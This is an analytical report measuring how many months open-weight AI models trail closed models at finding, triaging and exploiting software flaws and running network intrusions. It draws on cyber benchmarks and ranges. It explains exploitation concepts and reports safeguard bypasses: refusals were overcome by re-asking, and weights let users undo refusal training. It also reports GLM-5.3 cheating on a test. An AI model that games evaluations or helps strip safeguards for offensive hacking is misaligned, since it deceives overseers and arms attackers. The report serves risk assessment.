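# How far open-weight AI models trail the frontier at each stage of a cyberattack

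## The four stages of an attack and the models compared

AI models can now find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and work their way through a company's network, all with little human help. The best at this are closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's own service. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, reach the same level some months later. During this lag, defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards.

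An attack that begins with an unknown flaw has four stages. The attacker finds the flaw, judges whether it is worth exploiting, writes an exploit (a program or input that makes the flaw useful to an attacker), and then uses the exploit as part of a longer intrusion. A model can be good at one stage and poor at the next, so how far open-weight models trail the frontier may well differ from stage to stage.

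### One bug, from discovery to theft

Suppose a shop lets customers upload photographs, and a program on its server turns each one into a thumbnail. The program sets aside a fixed block of memory for the photograph's caption, but the programmer forgot to check that the caption fits. A caption that is too long overwrites whatever is stored next to the block. This is memory corruption, a class of bugs that let an input read or overwrite memory the program should have protected. These bugs are common in old and important software because C and C++, the languages used to write most operating systems and browsers, leave such checks to the programmer.

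Finding the bug starts from the program's source code or, if that isn't available, the compiled program. It ends with a suspected flaw and, ideally, a proof-of-concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw. In this example, the input is a photograph that crashes the thumbnail program. If the flaw already has a fix, a tester can easily check the finding by running the photograph through the flawed and repaired programs, since only the flawed one should crash. A flaw that has been disclosed or fixed but not patched everywhere is called an N-day. A zero-day has no fix available, so the finder has no repaired copy to compare with and has to convince the software's maintainers that the flaw is real.

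Some of these bugs are hard to find. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme giving selected organisations access to the company's Claude Mythos Preview model for defensive work, lists flaws the model had found. One had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw, because a test can run a line without using the input that makes it fail.

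A crash disrupts the shop but doesn't by itself let an attacker in. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof-of-concept shows that a bug is reproducible or reachable, not that an attacker could do harm with it. Triage means judging whether each reported bug is real, reachable by an attacker and exploitable. For the thumbnail bug, the person doing the triage would ask whether some other program shortens captions before they arrive, in which case the bug is real but nobody outside can reach it. They would also ask what sits next to the block. An overflow into unused space does nothing, but the bug is valuable to an attacker if the overflow reaches something the program uses to decide what to do next.

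Even a serious bug may give an attacker only limited power. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Anthropic, the flaw lets an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. That is a real problem for a firewall, but it doesn't give the attacker control of the machine.

Triage is harder to check than discovery. Evaluators can compare a model's verdicts with settled cases, such as bugs that the maintainers have ruled on or for which somebody has built an exploit. A working exploit proves that a bug is exploitable, but it is harder to confirm that a bug is not exploitable, because the lack of an exploit may only mean that nobody skilled enough has tried to build one.

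### Writing the exploit and using it

The exploit writer starts with a vulnerability that has passed triage and uses it to gain control in steps. The first step is to obtain exploit primitives, which are reliable but limited abilities such as reading or writing memory at a chosen address. With enough of these, the attacker can make the program continue from a point they choose. The final step is arbitrary code execution (ACE), the ability to run any instructions the attacker chooses on the target. On the shop's server, the attacker could now make the thumbnail program run their own code.

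Mitigations are built-in defences that make a bug harder to exploit without removing it. One of them puts the parts of a program or operating system at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who can overwrite memory first needs a way to learn the layout. In the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, this defence is called KASLR. Another mitigation is the sandbox, which confines the damage. V8, the engine that runs web pages' JavaScript in the Chrome browser, isolates the memory that holds a page's objects, so corrupting that memory does not immediately give an attacker control over the rest of the browser. An exploit for a well-defended target therefore has to get past several mitigations in a row, which may take more than one bug.

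The exploit also has to work reliably. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one try, which is why stability matters so much in exploits people buy and sell. In the invented case, a failed attempt would crash the thumbnail program, and someone at the shop might investigate.

Evaluators can check exploits automatically and quite strictly. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench, a test based on 41 since-patched flaws in V8. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, so it doesn't have to find or triage the flaw. Software then checks for 16 separate abilities, from reaching the flawed code up to ACE. For the more advanced abilities, it reruns the exploit with a different memory layout each time, so a hard-coded address won't pass.

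ExploitGym is a larger test, with 898 repaired flaws from the Linux kernel, V8 and a range of open-source projects. The model has to retrieve a secret string that it can reach only by running code with rights it should not have. A second model then judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226 strings, but only 157 of them through the intended flaw.

An attacker who can run arbitrary code on a thumbnail server still has to reach the customer database. In this last stage, the attacker searches the server for credentials, meaning passwords or digital keys left on it, uses them to log in to a second machine, and repeats the process until they reach the data. Some steps may need further exploits. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview chained several Linux kernel vulnerabilities to get from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

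Evaluators test this stage by having a model attempt a whole attack on a simulated network, called a cyber range, and counting the steps it completes. The range that comes up most often is "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

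The "whole attack" stage does not quite cover a whole attack, because AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the model could have got in by itself. The ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalls, AISI cannot tell from its progress alone whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

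Many real attacks skip some of these stages. With an N-day, someone else has already found the bug, and if a working exploit is in circulation, the attacker can go straight to the intrusion. An attacker with a stolen password doesn't need a bug at all. Other attacks end early, such as those on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues also test models on these, and there the exploit itself takes the money (in simulation), with no network to cross.

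### Why open release is permanent

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training produces and that determine its responses. A developer that keeps them private controls access to the model, so it can monitor what people ask, screen requests with separate filtering programs, ban accounts, or withdraw the model.

Anthropic has used most of these powers. It launched one model in two forms in June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that pass sensitive cybersecurity questions to Claude Opus 4.8, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to the organisations in Project Glasswing. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that within days the US government restricted access to both models and Anthropic suspended Fable 5.

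Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can suspend it, and they can copy it, share it and run it where the developer can't see. Monitoring, filters and bans depend on controlling access, so they don't stop someone who runs the model privately. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, still affects the downloaded model, but AISI notes that anyone who has the weights can often undo it easily.

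An attacker may not even need to remove a model's safeguards. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again a few times. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did not keep it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. Open models also attract honest users, partly because no provider can change or withdraw them.

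The remaining safeguards are those a developer applies before publication. It can withhold the weights, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Or it can leave dangerous material out of the training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only a small part of the gain. Further training may also undo them, and anyone who has the weights can do that training.

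### The models and their dates

An open-weight model often has two release dates. The developer may first offer the model through its own service and publish the weights days or months later. Until the weights are published, the developer can still monitor use and refuse requests. After that, attackers can run the model without safeguards.

Test scores for closed models can overstate what an ordinary customer gets, partly because developers restrict access. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 went only to selected organisations. GPT-6 Astra also went to selected organisations first, and OpenAI kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI also switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models before testing them.

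Most of the dates are firm. Those for the two oldest models come from Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* and *Claude Opus 4.6*. Those for two of the GPT models come from OpenAI's own announcements, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) and *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and the date for the newest one comes from Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). For the open-weight models, Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026) gives both dates for GLM-5.2, and Xu's *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models* gives the launch date of GLM-5.3.

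AISI places DeepSeek V4-Pro five months after Opus 4.5, which means April 2026, but doesn't give the day. Moonshot planned to publish the Kimi K3 weights by July 27, but publication on that date is unconfirmed. It promised the K3.1 Pro weights by November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that they were out. Z.ai has published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, but that is a smaller model than the GLM-5.3 in the table.

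| Model | Developer | First release | Weights published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 24, 2025 | closed | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 5, 2026 | closed | Epoch AI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 7, 2026 (selected organisations) | closed | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 23, 2026 | closed | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | June 9, 2026 (selected organisations) | closed | Constellation Research |
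| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | June 26, 2026 (limited preview) | closed | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 3, 2026 (selected organisations first) | closed | Axios |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 17, 2026 | closed | Rojas |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | no separate date | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 13, 2026 | June 16, 2026 | Willison |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 16, 2026 | planned by July 27, 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI |
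| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August 14, 2026 | delayed over cybersecurity risk | Xu; *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | October 23, 2026 | by November 5, 2026 | Constantin; TechNode |

The lag seems to vary with the type of test. AISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind the closed models on short tasks that test single skills, and almost seven months behind on its cyber ranges.

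## How a lag in months is measured

AISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 come from one evaluation of one model. They differ because a lag has a value only for a particular test and a particular score on that test. Take a stage of the attack, a test of that stage, and a threshold x, meaning a score on the test. Then:

lag at x = (date an open-weight model first scores at least x) − (date a closed model first scored at least x)

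In this report, the lag starts on the day anyone outside the developer can use the closed model, even if only a few selected organisations can, because defenders can start working with it then. The lag ends on the day the developer of the open-weight model publishes the weights.

Raschka (2026) measured the lag differently in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He compared general ability rather than hacking, and counted only closed models that the public could use. Leaving out models like Mythos Preview tends to make the lag shorter. He found that several big open-weight releases were roughly two to six months behind, from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 days for Amazon Ergo.

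Raschka also reports that the closed score matched by K3.1 Pro was 93 days old on December 3. Neither model had changed since the weights came out on November 4. The lag at release is fixed, but the age of the closed score that the best open-weight model can match grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model arrives. People call both measures "months behind", though they can differ a lot.

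### Scores, months and lags that have not ended

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had scored 32.2% on a test where the top American models averaged 76.2%. Converting this gap of 44 percentage points into months requires knowing when a closed model first scored about 32%. The lag could be a few months if closed models were improving quickly at the time, or a year if they were improving slowly.

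Similar gaps in score can correspond to different lags in months. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests of general ability into one score. In an earlier comparison, Epoch AI found open-weight models about 7 points behind the frontier, roughly the distance from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, which OpenAI covered in less than four months. For 2026, it found them 8 points behind, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months.

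The frontier has moved especially unevenly in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A jump like that immediately widens the gap in score between open-weight models and the frontier, but it doesn't change the lag for scores that open-weight models have already matched.

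Old tests can also hide a lag, because they no longer distinguish between models that score close to the maximum. Epoch AI reports that this happened with many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. An open-weight model that ties with the newest closed model on such a test may still be months behind on harder tasks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so using one fixed set to measure the gap over several years is a mistake.

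If no open-weight model has reached the threshold, only the minimum lag is known. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, contains one lag that had ended and one that had not. It compares seven models on two hacking tests: Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and CVE-Bench, in which the model must exploit known flaws in web applications.

The scores of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, can serve as thresholds for measuring the lag. Opus 4 scored 46.9% on Cybench. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which came out that August, scored 49.5%, so the lag on that test was about two and a half months. On CVE-Bench, Opus 4 scored 66.7%, while the best open-weight model in the comparison, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 50.5%. Kimi K2 Thinking came out five and a half months after Opus 4, so the lag on that test was longer than that by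 an unknown amount.

Leaving out lags that have not yet ended makes the average too low, because shorter lags are more likely to have ended. The error is largest at the hardest thresholds, which also matter most for serious attacks.

### The overall estimates

AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months. The lower end comes from 70 short tasks. AISI has 96 of these, but it used a subset so that it could compare the results with those of older models. The tasks have four levels of difficulty:

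| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | about 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model got five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI then averaged the success rates. Overall and at each of the four levels, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the overall success rate of Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

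These tasks cover several parts of an attack, including finding and exploiting flaws, working out what a compiled program does, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. A model could be two months behind at finding bugs and eight months behind at exploiting them, and you couldn't tell from the average. The average is also weighted towards easier work, since 43 of the 70 tasks are at the two lower difficulty levels and only eight need an expert.

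The upper end of the estimate comes from AISI's cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the ranges than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't at the frontier at release. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on that test, so the headline range of 4 to 7 months describes GLM-5.2 rather than V4-Pro.

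The lag had shortened from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open-weight models from January to September 2025. AISI warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) partly answers this question. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, puts the lag at about four and a half months and notes that AISI did not test exploit development.

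Epoch AI's estimate is a little longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the group's Cyber ECI, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The Cyber ECI is the cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As Epoch AI described it in June, it combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. The tests include ExploitBench, ExploitGym, hacking puzzles, attacks on smart contracts, and cyber ranges from AISI and OpenAI.

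Combining the tests takes some judgment. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow arbitrary code execution, so Epoch AI treats a score of 65% as full marks. Some tests score a single attempt, while others give credit if any of 8 or 16 attempts succeeds. The combined tests also include AISI's short tasks and ranges, so the two estimates are not independent and their rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

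The Cyber ECI provides very little information about the first stage of an attack, finding flaws in source code. In June, the best models scored near the maximum on every test of this skill that Epoch AI knew of. A six-month lag on the index is mostly a lag in exploitation, and partly a lag in carrying out whole intrusions.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count their six to seven months back from October, when they were writing, rather than from the release of GLM-5.3, so their estimate also isn't quite the lag defined above. They give scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 (from March), 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview (both from April).

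Mythos Preview was the first of the listed closed models to score at least 160, on April 7. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 but delayed releasing the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI was describing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by September 17. If the weights came out between the launch and September 17, the lag at a score of 160 was between 4.2 and 5.4 months, well within AISI's range.

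No open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview on the index by October 23, so the lag at a score of 165 was more than six and a half months and still growing. Yet in September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview had "now arrived", and named GLM-5.3. They were using a looser threshold, the ability to build complete exploits without human help. Whether open-weight models have "caught up with Mythos" therefore depends on the threshold used.

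CAISI combines its tests in a different way, using a method based on item response theory. This estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. The result works like a chess rating. In the assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a lead of d points:

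odds of the stronger model = odds of the weaker model × 10^(d/400)

If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. A model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1 and succeeds 91% of the time. On a harder task that the weaker model solves 1% of the time, the stronger model succeeds only about 9% of the time. The same difference in ability can therefore look large on one test and small on another, which is a good reason not to compare raw percentages between stages.

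The rating is still a score, and the assessment of Kimi K3 doesn't give a lag in months. K3's "overall" rating also comes from ExploitBench alone, because the testers could run only a few evaluations on the model. The other models' ratings cover more kinds of hacking, so the comparison is in effect between K3's exploit writing and the other models' general hacking ability.

### One model with several lags

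Kimi K3's results on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, show how much the threshold matters. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts but reached step 17 on average.

Mythos Preview was the first closed model to complete the attack. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested an early version and then a stronger one, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Selected organisations received the stronger version on April 7, so the lag is measured from that date.

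The lag ends on the day Moonshot published K3's weights, which it had planned to do by July 27. Raschka's data fit that date. He puts the lag at 95 days when K3's weights were released, and July 27 is 95 days after GPT-5.5 launched, although he doesn't say which model K3 matched.

For average progress, the natural comparison is Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps in AISI's tests. The early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22.

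| Threshold | Closed model reaches it | Kimi K3 reaches it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one complete attack in ten attempts | April 7 (Mythos Preview) | July 27 | 111 days, or 3.6 months |
| Average of 16 steps | February 5 (Opus 4.6) | July 27 | 172 days, or 5.7 months |
| Average of 17 steps | after February 5, by April 7 at the latest | July 27 | 3.6 to 5.7 months |
| Average of 22 steps | April 7 (Mythos Preview) | not reached | open-ended |

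The lag at 17 steps may be two months shorter than at 16, simply because Opus 4.6 just misses the higher threshold. A strict rule can give too much weight to a single step, so AISI's practice of looking for a closed model with *similar* performance makes sense, even though it is less exact.

The complete attack is also an unreliable threshold because a model can miss it by chance. If K3's true success rate is 10%, it had a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts. AISI would then have reported no complete attack, and the lag would have been open-ended instead of 3.6 months. The average is steadier because it uses all ten attempts, but an attacker who can try many targets may care more about the occasional success.

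### Where the measurements can go wrong

The token limit may be the largest source of error. Lyptus Research measured the length of task that models complete with 50% success, counted in the hours a human expert would need. The Decoder reports that the task length for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the limit was raised from 2 million to 10 million tokens. Lyptus found that task length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, the gain from the larger limit equals about ten months of progress, more than the 5.7-month lag Lyptus found for open-weight models.

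*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, mentions that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed, so part of that gain may come from the second attempt. Still, a limit that holds back one model more than another can easily shift the lag by months. This is a concern for the ranges, where AISI allows 100 million tokens per attempt. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, AISI found that performance was still rising at that limit.

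The same number of tokens also costs different amounts on different models. AISI put the cost of a full attempt at the range at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore run GLM-5.2 almost twice as long as Opus, and V4-Pro about 70 times as long. The extra time might not help, since GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11.

Some people who use open-weight models for security research complain that AISI's tests make the models look worse than they are. They say that Kimi K3 uses so many tokens that it reaches the limit too early, and that GLM-5.2 is better than Opus 4.6 at security work but gets worse in very long sessions. AISI partly agrees, saying that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do because it wasn't tuned for them.

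The complaint is weaker for the short tasks, because each open-weight model still matched the same closed models when AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, twenty times the original limit per attempt. The critics may well be right about the ranges. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled, as one would expect of a model that struggles with long sessions. An attacker might get around this with better software for managing the model's memory. If GLM-5.2 is as good as Opus 4.6 on the ranges, its lag is about four months instead of almost seven.

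Cheating, by contrast, raises scores. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had broken a test's instructions. If testers don't notice, the model gets credit for a skill it may not have, and the lag looks too short. Closed models take shortcuts too, so the effect on the comparison depends on which models do so undetected more often.

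UK AISI and CAISI tested closed models with their safeguards switched off, which reveals abilities that The Decoder describes as nearly impossible to reach through the public versions. This is the right way to measure the defenders' head start, because it compares what the models can do regardless of what they would refuse. But it doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by switching from a public closed model to an open-weight one, and that gain may be large even when the open-weight model is months behind.

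Whether the lag is counted to a model's launch or to the release of its weights usually matters less. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within 11 days of its launch, and the wait for K3.1 Pro's weights was about as long. Faisal counts four and a half months from Mythos 5 to K3.1 Pro's launch in October, and counting to the release of the weights makes it almost five. Maier (2026) observed in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that "open-weight" was only an intention during the wait, and that outsiders could not check Moonshot's numbers. The choice matters more for GLM-5.3, because the release date of its weights is uncertain by more than a month.

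Finally, many of these results rest on very few tasks or attempts. AISI's short tasks include only eight at the expert level, so reliably solving one more raises a model's score at that level by 12.5 percentage points. On the new ranges, each model made only 10 to 12 attempts per range, which Faisal notes is too few to rule out modest differences between K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5. Mantell and Stewart also advise caution with the Cyber ECI because some models' scores come from only a few tests. A one-month difference between two lags could easily be noise.

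## Finding vulnerabilities

The overall estimates of 4 to 7 months provide little information about the first stage of an attack. Measuring this stage separately is awkward because people use "finding bugs" to mean three different tasks. In recognition, a model has to notice what is wrong with a short piece of code. In reproduction, it gets a whole code base and a description of a known bug, and has to produce an input that triggers the bug. In search, it has to find bugs in a whole program without being given a description of them.

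The lag should grow from recognition to reproduction to search, because a small weakness that matters little on one short question adds up over a long search. To recognize the thumbnail bug, the model only has to read the few lines that copy the caption and notice the missing check. It is given everything it needs, and the question itself suggests that something is wrong. To reproduce the bug, the model has to find those lines, work out how a photograph reaches them, and build one that passes every earlier check, but it can run the program, see whether it crashes, and try again. In a search, thousands of other functions look about as suspicious. The model has to choose where to look, test guesses that are mostly wrong, and keep going for hours without knowing whether there is anything left to find.

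The same model can reproduce far more bugs when it gets more help. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1, tested with four levels of help, solved 3.45% of reproduction tasks without a description of the bug, 9.36% with one, and 17.12% with the most help.

There is a good argument, though, that the lag need not grow. A developer can split a search into many recognition tasks by showing a cheap model each file in turn. If that works, open-weight models should trail no further in searching for vulnerabilities than in recognising them.

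### Recognising a flaw in code one is shown

The argument comes from *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that builds AI systems for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In April 2026, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fort showed the relevant code for some of the flaws Mythos Preview had found to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight.

One flaw, a 17-year-old bug in the FreeBSD operating system, lets an attacker take complete control of a machine over the network. Each of eight models received the flawed function, an explanation of what it does, and a note that one of its values comes from outside. They had one attempt and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which people can run on their own computers.

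The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder to find because spotting it takes several steps of reasoning about how comparisons between very large numbers go wrong. The larger gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem, Kimi K2 worked out part of it, and Qwen3 32B rated the code as robust.

Fort acknowledges that the models didn't have to find the function in an operating system and that some prompts hinted at what to consider. He calls the results an upper bound on how well the models would do in a scan without such help. Most of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function, so some of the correct answers may reflect a tendency to call any code vulnerable.

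*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, a maker of code-scanning tools, used the same two bugs and included leading closed models. When shown only the FreeBSD function, the three closed models identified the flaw in all eight attempts, and Qwen 3.6-plus, which Semgrep counts as open-source, did so in seven. On the OpenBSD function, Qwen did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the flaw in all eight attempts. The closed models' results differed from each other at least as much as Qwen's differed from the best of them.

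All the models did worse when shown the whole file. On FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven attempts, but only after naming something else. GPT-5.4 named it as the main problem twice, and Qwen mentioned it once. On OpenBSD the order was reversed. Qwen mentioned the right function every time, though only once as the main problem, and Opus never mentioned it. This is an early sign that skill at recognizing vulnerabilities doesn't carry over to searching for them, though a file is still a tiny part of an operating system.

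The length of the lag in recognition is unknown because nobody has established when a closed model first passed these tests. But open-weight models have already caught up on simple bugs like the one in FreeBSD. The gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, eight months before Mythos Preview, were good enough for an attacker who already knew which function to examine.

### Reproducing a known bug

The usual test of whether models can reproduce known bugs is *CyberGym*, which contains 1,507 of them from 188 software projects. Developers mostly report results on "Level 1", where the model gets the flawed source code and a description of the bug, and has to submit an input that triggers it. When the test came out in June 2025, the best combinations of model and supporting software solved about 20% of the tasks. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, puts the best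 single model of the time, Claude Sonnet 4, at 17.9%. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026.

Open-weight models have improved almost as fast. noze lists 23.5% for Z.ai's GLM-4.7, 43.2% for GLM-5 and 68.7% for GLM-5.1. Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) notes that this score beat those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. DeepSeek reports 88.1% for V4.1 Flash, according to Build Fast with AI's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash review*.

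These scores put the lag at the level of Mythos Preview (83.1%) at about five months. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai planned to release the model's weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. If Z.ai kept to that plan, the lag was 4.7 months. If it was late, the lag was at most 5.1 months, because DeepSeek published the weights of V4.1 Flash on September 10, the day it launched the model (The Next Web, *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*). Both figures depend on scores that the developers measured themselves.

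Several companies claim scores above 90% on CyberGym, and depthfirst found that some of the remaining failures come from the test itself. For example, a model may trigger a different bug from the intended one, or the description may not match the fix. CyberGym scores therefore don't establish that the best open-weight and closed models are now equally good, even at reproduction.

The software around the model also affects CyberGym scores. 0dev's *Chinese Open-Source AI Solution DoGNAVY Ranks Third Globally in CyberGym Benchmark* reports a score of 90.8% for a system that uses only GLM-5.2, which is higher than the score Z.ai reported for the newer GLM-5.3. A difference between two CyberGym scores may therefore partly reflect how well each team built the software around its model.

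Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) avoids some of these problems by using newer bugs and running every model with the same software. In 60 tasks, the model has to crash a program without being told what the bug is, which is closer to searching for vulnerabilities. In the other 56, it has to repair a bug. On November 5, Meta's Muse Wonder led with 80.4% across both kinds of task, followed by Kimi K3 with 75.2%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 73.7% and GLM-5.3 with 72.1%. Muse Wonder's lead over Kimi K3 is about six tasks.

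Vals AI counts refusals as failures, which probably explains why GPT-6 Astra scored only 41.1%. The ranking is therefore a reasonable guide to what customers get from closed models, but not to their skill. It also includes few older closed models, so it gives only a minimum for the lag. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 and came out a month before the planned release of K3's weights, so the lag at K3's score was at least a month.

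The gap was wider on harder targets. *SEC-bench Pro* (May 2026) gives models only the type of flaw and the source files to review, and its targets include the browser engines V8 and SpiderMonkey. The paper compares how much effort GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 put into each bug, but leaves out the open-weight models because they solved too few. The open-weight models it tested predate GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so the gap on this test may have narrowed.

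### The same models on easy and hard tasks

Most of these tests cover one task, and the models differ from test to test. Forescout, however, tested the same models on recognition, exploit writing and search. The company sells security products, including a suite of AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI-assisted attackers are a growing threat.

In 2025, Forescout tested 50 models, including commercial models, open models and some that criminals advertised on underground forums. It found that 55% failed at basic vulnerability research (recognising a flaw in a short program) and 93% failed at writing an exploit. Only three models, all commercial, helped produce a reliable exploit, and a researcher had to do much of the work.

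In 2026, Forescout repeated the exercises with eight models, which could now use a terminal and work without help. All of them passed both recognition exercises, and half produced a working exploit. Forescout also added a test in which the models searched code for flaws. Its analysts chose a version of OpenNDS, software that runs the login pages of many Wi-Fi networks, that they knew had serious flaws. They removed some of the easier ones, gave each model the code, and asked it five times to find any flaw that would let an attacker run code remotely.

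| Model | Type | Recognition (two exercises) | Easier exploit | Harder exploit | Successful searches out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | both | yes | yes | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | closed | both | yes | no | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | closed | both | refused | refused | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open-weight | both | yes | yes | 0 |
| GLM-5 | open-weight | both | yes | no | 0 |
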